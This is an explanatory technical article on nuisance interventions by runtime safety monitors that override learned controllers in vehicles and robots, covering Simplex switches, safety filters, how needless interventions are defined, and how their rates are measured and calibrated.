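# Nuisance interventions by runtime safety monitors that override learned controllers

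## How a safety monitor overrides a learned controller

A runtime safety monitor checks an automated system while it operates and takes control away from the main controller when the next action looks unsafe. Engineers add these monitors to learned policies, which are controllers trained on data or by trial and error rather than programmed with written rules. The usual example is a neural network that drives a car. An intervention, or override, occurs when the monitor replaces or changes the policy's command. Some interventions prevent accidents, but nuisance interventions occur when nothing is wrong. They interrupt useful work, can cause harm of their own and can lead people to switch the monitor off.

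In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) had the neural network TransFuser++ drive a car towards a stationary obstacle in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place. The car hit it in all ten runs. They then added a separate monitor that can apply the brakes and that reads the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The car did not collide in any of the ten runs with the monitor.

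In this system, the learned policy takes in camera images and LiDAR points and outputs a path and commands for steering, throttle and brake. The monitor also receives the LiDAR points and detects obstacles with a classical geometric algorithm that uses no neural network. Decision logic then checks the policy's detections, speed and commands against the obstacles the monitor found. If the policy has missed an obstacle that matters, the logic discards the policy's command and hands control to the fallback, the action or controller that takes over during an intervention. Here the fallback is braking to a full stop, on the assumption that a stationary car is safe.

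The geometric algorithm is simple enough that its designers could prove it will detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. More distant obstacles must therefore be taller for detection to be guaranteed. For an obstacle of a given height, the inequality gives the maximum distance at which detection is guaranteed, which limits how fast the car can travel and still stop in time. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still.

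Bansal and colleagues then moved the obstacle into the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The car finished its route in every run without the monitor, but in only one run in ten with it. The monitor had no information about lanes, so it treated any nearby object as dangerous and braked, as designed. Each run ended once the car came to a full stop, so the figure counts emergency stops but doesn't show how long a real car would have stayed stopped.

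### Why engineers add a part they can check

The most direct approach would be to prove the policy itself safe, but Bansal and colleagues note that existing methods demand heavy computation and do not scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a proof also needs a written specification of correct behaviour, and nobody has a good one for an open-ended neural network. A high benchmark score cannot replace a proof, because it measures one model and does not show how the whole vehicle will behave in conditions missing from the training data.

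*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial led by the US Air Force, cites the commercial aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so testing alone would take too long to show that a controller meets that threshold.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) also lists more mundane reasons to distrust the policy: objects that never appeared in training, small malicious changes to the input, and graphics processors whose response times vary. The network also typically runs on a large operating system full of third-party code, which attackers can exploit. The paper proposes running the network and the monitor on the same chip in two strictly isolated compartments, so that a failure or break-in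 on the network's side cannot disable the monitor.

A monitor only has to keep the car out of a defined set of bad states, while a policy has to drive well. Hobbs and colleagues conclude from this that the proof of the monitor does not get harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the policy. They caution that although a monitor raises confidence in the system, engineers still need some confidence in the policy to begin with.

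The argument for putting such a system into service uses three older terms. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software functions working correctly. A hazard analysis is a systematic search, during design, for ways a system could cause harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The switch and the filter

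Most monitored controllers descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. An uncertified advanced controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A baseline controller, certified in advance, can keep the machine inside a prescribed safety region. A certified decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave that region within the next control period.

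The safety region must exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, because machines have inertia. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a wall. Let *d* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed, in units that make the hardest possible braking equal to 1. The car needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so it can avoid the wall only while *v*² ≤ 2*d*. At *d* = 8 the limit is *v* = 4, so a car travelling at 5 will hit the wall whatever the controller does. At every step, the decision module therefore computes the state that the policy's command would lead to. It lets the command through if that state satisfies the inequality and replaces it with full braking otherwise. Full braking from any state inside the region keeps the car inside the region, so the car can always stop before the wall.

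A monitor that switches to a backup controller also needs a rule for handing control back. Nesti and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum with a neural network and computed an index that was 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the region from which their backup controller could recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until it fell below 0.1. With a single threshold, control might have switched back and forth many times a second.

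A provably safe backup controller may be infeasible to build for a machine with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the requirement that the backup be proven safe. Its backup controller generates a sequence of commands, starting with the learned policy's command. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and can stay safe indefinitely afterwards. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the last sequence that passed.

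Aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. The architecture is the same whether the supervised controller is a neural network or a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

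A switch is abrupt. It can wear out actuators, and passengers feel it. The main alternative is a safety filter, which changes the policy's command as little as possible. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues present, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖², subject to *a*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)*u* + *b*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ≥ 0 for every safety constraint *i*.

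Here *x* is the machine's state, *u*<sub>des</sub> is the policy's command and *u* is the command sent to the machine. The constraints admit only commands that keep the machine inside its safe region. The filter passes the policy's command unchanged if it satisfies them and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. For the car and the wall, let *h* = 2*d* − *v*², which is zero at the edge of the region. With acceleration *u*, the rate of change of *h* is −2*v*(1 + *u*). At the edge this must not be negative, which leaves only *u* = −1, full braking. Further from the edge the filter can brake less hard, so it tends to intervene earlier and more gently than a switch. It also requires extra computation at every step and a differentiable model of the machine.

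Researchers now use these designs around learned controllers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the approach as a common architecture and extends the check from collisions to whether the vehicle can still complete its route. Zheng and colleagues make Simplex the operating layer of their proposed scheme for machines that contain large pretrained models. However, the hardware examples are research rovers and test vehicles, so they provide little evidence about production cars.

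### What the monitor checks

Many monitors enforce a fixed rule, or several rules that together form a safety envelope. Nesti and colleagues defined three zones around a small rover, based on its LiDAR distances. The monitor capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a human operator acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) puts a similar layer over a learned policy in a full-scale vehicle. The layer limits the speed to 15 km/h in initial tests and the deviation from the lane centre to 0.8 metres. It brakes hard if the policy outputs invalid numbers, the camera feed stops or the vehicle leaves a permitted area.

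A rule can also concern the meaning of an action. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the learned policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and text into driving commands. The monitor compares the direction of the predicted path with the current navigation instruction and switches to a rule-based planner when they conflict. That planner reads the true positions of all other road users from the simulator, information that a fallback on a real road would not have.

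Other monitors predict where the machine could go. Those that use reachability analysis estimate every state the machine could reach from its present one, and intervene if any of those states is unsafe. The F-16 system uses a simpler method, projecting the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and acting when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. When the machine's behaviour is uncertain, the monitor projects a tube of possible paths instead of a single one. Prediction adapts to new surroundings better than a region that engineers computed in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. Nesti and colleagues say that full reachability analysis may need more memory and processing power than a real-time system has available.

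The remaining approach monitors the policy instead of the road. A learned detector estimates how uncertain the network is, or how far the current input lies from the training data, and raises an alarm when either measure is high. One technique trains several networks separately and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. Such detectors need no equations of motion, which makes them attractive in settings that are hard to model. Bansal and colleagues point out that they can flag unreliable outputs but give no firm guarantee. Both measures are only indirect signs of danger, since an unfamiliar scene may be harmless and a malicious input can make a network wrong with very high confidence, as Nesti and colleagues note.

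### Four outcomes and two errors

Whatever the monitor checks, judging its performance requires knowing whether there was a demand, a situation in which harm would follow if the monitor did not intervene. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether there was a demand and whether the monitor intervened.

| | Demand | No demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor intervenes** | Correct intervention | Nuisance intervention |
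| **Monitor does not intervene** | Missed intervention | Correct non-intervention |

Hobbs and colleagues describe the same grid in statistical terms, calling a needless manoeuvre a Type I error and a failure to prevent a collision a Type II error. A response that comes too late also counts as a Type II error. A nuisance intervention may result from a fault, such as a false sensor reading, or from a monitor that is working as designed but is cautious.

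Reducing one of the two errors usually increases the other, because the monitor must act before the harm, on incomplete evidence, when some harmless situations look just like dangerous ones. A boundary that catches more dangerous situations therefore also catches more harmless ones. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because wider ones would have caused many false stops in their corridor, which was about two metres wide. They judged the small zones acceptable because the network could command no more than 1 metre per second.

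Mehmood and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, a decision module could reject every new command and still meet their definition of correctness, provided that it starts with a safe sequence to follow. They therefore also prove transparency, which means that the policy keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a safe way out and the backup controller and decision module are both optimal. Real monitors are not optimal, and this causes nuisance interventions.

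Better information can ease the trade-off between safety and nuisance interventions. In the neighbouring-lane experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave the monitor the learned policy's own estimate of where the lanes ran. For an obstacle outside the car's lane, the monitor now released the throttle instead of braking. The car finished seven runs in ten, up from one in ten, still without a collision. But the monitor now relied on part of the system it was supposed to guard against. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the probabilities that the lane fault and the obstacle fault reach the driving commands, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of failure is *f*₁ with the original monitor and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the better-informed one. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are each 10%, the risk rises from 10%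 to 10.9%, compared with 19% with no monitor.

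## What counts as a nuisance intervention

A nuisance intervention is any intervention without a demand. It is spurious if a fault or a wrong input caused it, as when a LiDAR reports an object that does not exist. It is over-cautious if the monitor worked as designed, as when it makes an emergency stop for an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. Engineers can remove spurious interventions by repairing or replacing the part at fault, but to remove over-cautious ones they have to change the rule or give the monitor better information.

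### False alerts, nuisance alerts and spurious trips

Aviation and the process industry had names for nuisance interventions long before engineers added safety monitors to neural networks, but the two fields classify them differently.

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance on cockpit warnings from the US aviation regulator, sorts unwanted alerts by cause. A false alert is an incorrect alert caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert occurs when the system works as designed but the particular condition does not call for an alert. The FAA's "nuisance" therefore matches only the over-cautious kind of nuisance intervention. Both FAA terms also describe messages to a crew, who then decide what to do, rather than control actions that a machine takes by itself.

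In chemical plants and on oil platforms, a safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the normal controls, that automatically brings the plant to a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, distinguish three levels of unwanted activation. In a spurious operation, a single element such as a valve activates. In a spurious trip, the system carries out a whole safety function. In a spurious shutdown, the process itself stops, partly or fully. An activation counts as spurious whatever its cause, so long as no "specified process demand" was present. The cause may be broken hardware or a false demand, such as when a fire detector responds to reflected sunlight or to a real flame from a welder at work.

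Defining a spurious activation as one without a specified demand can miss unnecessary shutdowns. Vatn (2022), in the reliability lecture notes *TPK4120*, defines a demand as an event or condition that requires the safety function in order to prevent or limit harm. But he counts an activation as spurious only when no *predefined* demand is present, and engineers choose which demands to predefine. In an example from Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, the demand is a pressure of 48 bar, which is also the rating of the equipment that the shutdown valves protect. If the engineers had set the limit at 40 bar, a shutdown at 41 bar would answer a predefined demand, and nobody would record it as spurious, although the equipment could have taken the pressure. The IADC Lexicon's *Spurious Activation* reproduces a wider definition from an ISO technical report, under which a spurious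 activation is an untimely demand of a safety function when it is not needed. That definition would include the shutdown at 41 bar, but it does not specify who decides what was needed.

Applying the definitions to five events shows where each vocabulary runs out.

| Event | Kind of nuisance intervention | FAA term | Process-industry term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken sensor reports a hazard | Spurious | False alert | Spurious trip |
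| A working fire detector mistakes sunlight for flame | Spurious | Unclear: the reading is wrong, but no part has failed | Spurious trip |
| A fire detector reacts to a welder's flame | Over-cautious | Nuisance alert | Spurious trip |
| The system acts at a limit that is too low | Over-cautious | Nuisance alert | None: the limit is the specified demand |
| The system acts when needed, but too harshly | None: there was a demand | None | None |

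The fourth row matters most for learned controllers because a safety envelope around a neural network is a set of predefined limits. If a developer adopts the process industry's wording, every stop at those limits counts as a proper response, however wide the margins are.

### The outcome that nobody sees

When a monitor misses a real danger, the resulting accident is evidence of the miss, but when a monitor brakes the car, no recording shows what would have happened if the car had driven on. This counterfactual problem affects both correct and needless interventions.

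Researchers can find out whether an intervention was needed by switching it off in a laboratory, but nobody can responsibly disable the brakes on a public road to do the same. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a monitor that watches a learned boundary between safe and unsafe states. With the monitor's stop disabled, 83 of 180 runs with a fault left the safe region and the other 97 stayed inside. If a monitor had stopped all 180 runs early, their recordings would not have shown which 83 needed the stop.

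Another laboratory method is to create needless interventions on purpose. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) adds random false interventions to a policy's training, so the researchers know which ones were false. Each false intervention ends the episode, so the policy cannot learn from the states that would have followed. A monitor in service leaves the same gaps in the data, but no labels show which of its interventions were false.

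### Four ways to decide

Since the missing outcome cannot be observed, developers have to reconstruct it or put something else in its place.

The simplest substitute is to have experts watch the recordings. A reviewer can consider context that no formula captures, such as a pedestrian looking down at a phone. But the recording shows what happened after the takeover, and a reviewer who has seen the pedestrian stop will find it hard to judge the braking without hindsight. Reviewers also differ. The FAA asks for a representative population of pilots with varied backgrounds to evaluate an alerting system, which avoids relying on one expert's opinion. If the recording comes only from the sensor that misled the monitor, reviewers may also see an object that wasn't there.

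Researchers can use simulated replay to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restores saved states of a simulated robot and lets its policy continue, after checking that a restored run reproduces the original. For a car, the estimate depends on how well the simulation models people nearby, because a replayed pedestrian has to react to a car that no longer brakes. Small random differences can also change the outcome, so repeated replays give a probability of harm but can't establish what would have happened on the day.

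A third method compares the intervention with what a competent human would have done. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how, for the F-16's ground-collision system, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. This comparison shows whether people will accept an intervention, which matters because pilots can switch the system off, but it is weaker evidence that the intervention was needed. A person may become uncomfortable long before the last moment at which recovery is possible, or may not become uncomfortable at all if they cannot see the hazard. Human caution also becomes part of the standard, since a careful driver brakes even for pedestrians who turn out to stop.

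A fixed physical criterion is the easiest method to apply at scale. One example is time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 15 metres per second has two seconds left. Two analysts with the same data will get the same answer, but they will also get two seconds if the obstacle is a wall on the outside of a bend and the car is about to steer away from it. Air traffic has a similar problem. Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined 36,689 instructions to pilots from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, because some aviation organisations wanted fewer such instructions, especially where the system's alerting criteria conflict with vertical separations that air traffic controllers use normally and safely.

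A fixed criterion can also become circular. If the monitor brakes at two seconds and the analyst defines a demand as anything under two seconds, a monitor with correct inputs can never make a nuisance intervention, so the nuisance rate will look excellent whatever the threshold. The pressure limit of 40 bar has the same problem.

### Ghosts, harsh fallbacks and repeated switching

Braking for a sensor ghost is the clearest nuisance intervention. Nothing was on the road, so there was no demand, and the intervention was spurious because a wrong input caused it. The monitor's logic may still have been faultless, since braking was the right response to the reading it received. Judging interventions by "what was known at the time" therefore requires specifying which information counts. If the standard is the monitor's own readings, braking for a ghost is justified and spurious interventions are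 no longer counted. The standard has to be what a correctly working sensor would have reported.

Suppose a child runs into the road, the policy fails to react, and the monitor takes over in time. Moderate braking would have been enough, but the fallback brakes as hard as it can and then leaves the car standing in a live lane. This is a correct intervention because there was a demand. The needless harshness is a defect of the fallback and does not show up in a count of nuisance interventions. *Learn then Bet* (2026), which builds monitors for software agents, makes the same distinction. Its guarantees cover false intervention and detection, while the effect of the action that follows depends on the application. A fallback can also be dangerous. The IADC Lexicon's *Spurious Action* reproduces a note from the same ISO report that a spurious safety action is not necessarily safe, and Lundteigen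 and Rausand give the example of an airbag that goes off while someone is driving.

Developers can record the severity of interventions separately from their frequency. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does so for image classifiers whose input data change over time. Its interventions include light adjustments to the model and disruptive steps, such as retraining it or rolling it back to an earlier version. On one benchmark, a method that adjusts the model constantly intervened in 82% of the time steps that were already safe, but none of those interventions was disruptive. A method that retrains on a fixed schedule had a lower overall rate, 21%, but a disruptive rate of 5%. The fixed schedule looks better on the overall rate alone, but an operator whose work is disrupted by retraining might prefer the constant adjustments. For a car, the equivalent record would include peak deceleration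 and the time spent stationary, for correct interventions as well as needless ones.

When a monitor switches repeatedly, the number of nuisance interventions depends on whether each activation is counted separately. If a monitor takes control and hands it back ten times while a car passes a parked lorry, and the policy would have passed safely without it, that could count as ten nuisance interventions or one. If this happens once in every hundred trips, the rate is either ten or one per hundred trips. The FAA's guidance describes a similar way of grouping alerts, the umbrella message, which replaces several alerts that have a common cause. When an engine shuts down, the crew sees one message about the engine instead of separate ones about the generator, the hydraulic pump and the air supply. Grouped in the same way, the ten activations near the lorry count as one nuisance intervention.

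Both numbers are useful. The single intervention indicates how often the monitor misjudged a situation, while the ten activations indicate wear on the brakes and a rule that hands control back too early. Activations belong in one group only if they have a common cause, so if the monitor brakes for the lorry and then for a ghost fifty metres further on, those are two interventions. If the lorry had posed a real danger at any point, the group would contain a correct intervention, and the developer would have to check each activation to see whether there was a demand for it.

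### The pedestrian at the kerb

A pedestrian walks briskly towards the road. The learned policy keeps the vehicle's speed constant, but the monitor brakes, and the pedestrian then stops at the kerb. Whether the braking was a nuisance intervention depends on how a decision made under uncertainty should be judged, which is disputed.

One side judges an intervention by what would have happened without it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) applies this standard to language models, which produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Its filter blocks a token when the chance of a safe ending drops below a threshold. The paper counts an intervention as unnecessary if the text would have ended safely anyway, and it proves a limit on how often this happens across many texts. The limit doesn't require deciding whether any particular intervention was unnecessary,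 but the proof assumes the filter uses the true chance of a safe ending, and in practice the filter must use a learned estimate.

The other approach uses only the information available when the monitor acted. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* counts an intervention as false if the risk at that moment was already below the safety target, regardless of what happened later. By this standard, braking for the pedestrian was correct if the chance of a collision exceeded the tolerable level.

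The choice of standard can greatly change the count. For example, a monitor might brake for 100 pedestrians walking towards the kerb, each with a 20% chance of being hit if the car continues, and for 100 people standing at bus stops, each with a 0.1% chance. About 80 of the first group and nearly all of the second would have been safe anyway, so roughly 180 of the 200 interventions are nuisances when judged by outcome. If the tolerable risk is 1%, only the 100 interventions at bus stops are nuisances when judged by information. If the developer then teaches the monitor to ignore people at bus stops, the nuisance share falls from 90% to 80% when judged by outcome and from 50% to zero when judged by information.

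The remaining 80% is the best argument for judging interventions by the information available at the time. No sensor can detect a decision a pedestrian has not yet made, so the figure depends on how unpredictable people are as much as on how good the monitor is. To reduce it, a developer would have to make the car brake later, when harm was nearly certain, which would be too late for some of the 20 pedestrians who needed it to stop.

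Judging an intervention by the information the monitor had can excuse a badly informed monitor. Braking for every nearby object is reasonable for a monitor that cannot detect lanes, so its needless stops in the neighbouring-lane experiment would all count as correct. The standard works only if it refers to the information a well-equipped monitor could have had, which requires deciding what equipment it is reasonable to expect. A needless stop also throws the passenger against the seat belt and makes the driver behind brake, however reasonable the decision was.

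A demand is defined as a situation in which harm would follow without the intervention, so this definition judges interventions by outcome. Braking for a pedestrian who would have stopped anyway therefore counts as over-cautious, though it can still be sensible given the information available at the time. The label identifies a burden on road users but does not prove a design error. Judging by outcome suits an estimate of the total burden, while a decision about whether to change the monitor is better based on the information it had. A published rate means little unless it is clear which standard was used.

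The same dispute arises when the car breaches its safety envelope but the policy would have recovered, except that the uncertainty is now about the policy rather than a stranger's next step. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* calls an intervention a false positive only if the intervention criteria were not met, so under that definition a stop after a real breach is never a false positive. Such a stop is over-cautious judged by its outcome, but it was correct given the information available beforehand, unless someone had good evidence that the policy would recover. Engineers usually add a monitor because they lack that evidence.

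Judging by outcome also makes the label depend on the version of the policy. If developers retrain the policy so that it recovers from more breaches, some stops that used to be correct become nuisance interventions, even though the monitor and its limits have not changed.

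## How the rate is measured

Developers who agree on which interventions are nuisances can still publish very different rates for the same monitor, because they may count nuisance interventions per check, per episode or trip, per hour, per kilometre, or as a share of all the monitor's interventions. Converting between these rates requires knowing things such as how fast a vehicle travels and how often real danger arises.

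### One monitor in five units

Suppose a monitor checks a car's situation 10 times a second, with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per check. That is 36,000 checks an hour, so if the checks are independent, the monitor makes 36,000 × 0.00001 = 0.36 nuisance interventions an hour. The table also uses an average speed of 50 km/h, trips of 20 minutes, one demand per 1,000 hours and a coverage of 99%, meaning the monitor handles 99% of demands.

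| Unit | Nuisance interventions |
|---|---|
| Per check | 1 in 100,000 |
| Per hour | 0.36 |
| Per kilometre | 0.0072, or one every 139 km |
| Per trip | 11% of trips have at least one |
| Share of all interventions | 99.7% |

In the last row, the monitor makes an average of 0.99 correct interventions and 360 nuisance interventions in 1,000 hours, so only about 0.3% of its interventions are necessary. It is right on 99.999% of safe checks and 99% of demands, but the base rate of demands is so low, at one per 36 million checks, that even a tiny false-alarm probability produces far more nuisance interventions than correct ones. For half of the interventions to be necessary, that probability would have to fall to about 1 in 36 million per check.

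The share of interventions that are necessary also depends on how often demands occur. On roads with a demand every 10 hours, the same monitor would make 99 correct interventions and 360 nuisance ones per 1,000 hours, so 22% would be necessary. A developer therefore can't use the share to compare monitors tested in different places. It is still the relevant figure for a driver judging whether the next emergency stop is likely to be necessary.

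Results from a staged scenario must also be converted from a rate per encounter to a rate over time. The neighbouring-lane experiment produced nine needless stops in ten runs. At that rate, a car that passed one such obstacle an hour would stop needlessly 0.9 times an hour, and a car that passed one a week would do so about four times a month. Estimating the actual rate requires a count of such obstacles on real roads, which the experiment can't provide.

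### When checks are not independent

Two checks a tenth of a second apart use almost the same sensor data, so a reflection that causes a false alarm on one will probably cause a false alarm on the next. This correlation doesn't change the average of 0.36 false alarms an hour, but it makes them occur in runs. If a run averages ten false alarms and lasts a second, they cause 0.036 separate interventions an hour, or one every 28 hours. The share of interventions that are necessary then rises from 0.3% to 2.7%. Multiplying the per-check probability by the number of checks therefore overstates the number of nuisance interventions, here by a factor of ten.

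Correlation also weakens a common remedy, waiting for several alarms in a row before intervening. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. If checks were independent, such a rule would reduce the example's 0.36 interventions an hour to one every three million years. But if a false check has a 90% chance of being followed by another, which produces the runs of ten, then 81% of runs last at least three checks and the rule removes only 19% of the interventions. The rate has to be measured in a test with the rule in place, because multiplying the probabilities as if checks were independent gives a rate that is far too low.

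### How long a test has to be

Driving without a nuisance intervention puts an upper bound on the rate of such interventions. If nuisance interventions occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>. This probability drops to 5% when *λT* = 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*.

To show that nuisance interventions occur less than once in 10,000 hours, the developer needs about 30,000 hours of driving without one. That is 3.4 years of continuous driving by one car, or five to six weeks for 100 cars that each drive eight hours a day. At 50 km/h, it is 1.5 million kilometres. One nuisance intervention during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours.

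The test is also hard to pass. A monitor with a true rate of one event in 20,000 hours, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of running for 30,000 hours without an event. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 134,000 hours.

The same arithmetic applies to episodes, where it takes 59 successes in a row to show an error rate below 5%. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) points out that catching 30 dangerous situations out of 30 does not prove that a warning system misses fewer than 5%, because a system that misses exactly 5% would catch all 30 about one time in five.

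Three assumptions stand behind the 3/*T* bound, and learned controllers strain all of them:

- The rate is constant. Thirty thousand hours of summer driving say little about low winter sun.
- The software does not change. An update to the learned policy restarts the count even if nobody touches the monitor, because the policy determines how often the car comes near the monitor's limits. The proof of the monitor may survive retraining, as Hobbs and colleagues argue, but the measured nuisance rate does not. A new policy that passes closer to parked cars will trigger more stops.
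- The exposure is representative. Hours on a motorway can't stand in for hours outside a school.

### Conformal calibration, step by step

Developers of learned detectors often choose the rate first and set the alarm threshold to match, rather than measuring the rate after the monitor is built. The usual method is conformal calibration, which needs recordings of successful runs but no examples of failure. The detector produces a score at each moment, and a high score suggests trouble. For a target of 5%, the procedure is as follows.

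1. Record 99 successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Keep the highest score from each run.
3. Sort the 99 highest scores from smallest to largest.
4. With *N* runs and a target of *ε*, find the rank *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
5. Use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm in service whenever the score exceeds it.

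*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains the formula by ranking. If one new successful run is added from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The run causes an alarm only if that score is in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old runs and the new one is equally likely. It holds for any detector, so a useless detector will have the same false-alarm rate as a good one but will miss more failures.

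A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19, so its threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, and a single unusual run can change it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses only ten runs for each of its two real-world tasks. At 5%, the formula would set the threshold at the 11th smallest of ten scores, which does not exist, so no finite threshold can guarantee the target.

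Leaving out the "+ 1" in the formula matters when runs are few. With 20 runs, the uncorrected 95% point is the 19th smallest score, which a new run exceeds with a probability of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The correct point is the 20th smallest score. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected version, so it treats its level as approximate.

Even the correct formula gives a 5% false-alarm rate only as an average over all the calibration sets a developer might collect. Feldman and colleagues note that the rate varies from set to set. The true rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 10% with 19 calibration runs, and a 2.5% chance with 99.

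A single threshold for the whole run can work poorly because some phases of a task always produce higher scores. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *SAFE* (2025) let the threshold vary over time. In the version that Römer and colleagues describe, one part of the calibration runs supplies the average score at each moment. The other part shows how far successful runs stray from that average at their worst moment, which determines how far above the average the threshold must be. The guarantee still covers the whole run, so at most 5% of successful runs will ever cross the threshold.

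Calibrating an alarm threshold separately for each step does not guarantee the same false-alarm rate over a whole run. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent steps, 64% of successful runs would have at least one. Römer and colleagues tested a per-step threshold, and it flagged 35% of the successful test runs, more than twice as many as either of their whole-run thresholds.

Combining detectors also changes the rate. If a monitor intervenes when either of two detectors alarms, and each has a 5% limit on false alarms, the combined limit is 10%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that this can happen with its own pair of detectors. If both must alarm, as in Römer and colleagues' main design, the limit stays at 5%.

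### Which of the two errors the guarantee covers

Calibrating a monitor on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed interventions, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet that limit. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only successes, and that a matching guarantee for failures would require failure data, which are dangerous to collect.

Other researchers apply the same ranking argument to dangerous situations, which limits missed interventions but not false alarms. In Luo and colleagues' method, at most a chosen fraction of dangerous situations will pass without a warning. They point out that a system that always warns would meet this limit, so they also measure the false-alarm rate, which was below 1% in many of their set-ups. Feldman and colleagues have a person watch a robot's runs and stop each one when it becomes unsafe. In service, an alarm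 sounds when the robot's state comes close to those at which the person stopped it. In one simulation, an autonomous quadcopter collided in 52% of its demonstration runs. With a warning system calibrated on 25 of the failures to miss at most 20%, there were no collisions in 50 test runs. They remark that warnings were necessarily frequent because the policy was so often unsafe.

Published papers use "guarantee at 5%" for both kinds of result, so readers have to check which runs were used for calibration. The guarantee is also weaker than the 95% confidence from a long road test, because it applies to each new case separately and errors can still cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail at once. They found little correlation between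 such failures in two real driving datasets.

The unit matters here as well, because a per-run limit allows more false alarms an hour when runs are shorter. With a limit of 5% per run and one-minute tasks, a robot that works continuously performs 60 runs an hour and may have three false alarms in that time, more than eight times the rate of the monitor in the first example. With ten-minute tasks, the same limit allows 0.3 an hour.

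Conformal calibration also requires a lot of data to support very low false-alarm rates. For one-minute tasks, one false alarm in 10,000 hours is one in 600,000 runs. The ranking formula requires at least 599,999 successful runs to support that target, or about 10,000 hours of recordings.

### Monitoring that stays valid at any time

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* presents a monitor that limits false alarms without calibration runs. A barrier certificate is a function *B* of the machine's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average as the machine runs. These properties ensure that a machine starting in state *x*<sub>0</sub> leaves the safe region with probability at most *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>). When a neural network has learned *B* from data, *B* may rise on average, so the monitor tests for this during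 operation.

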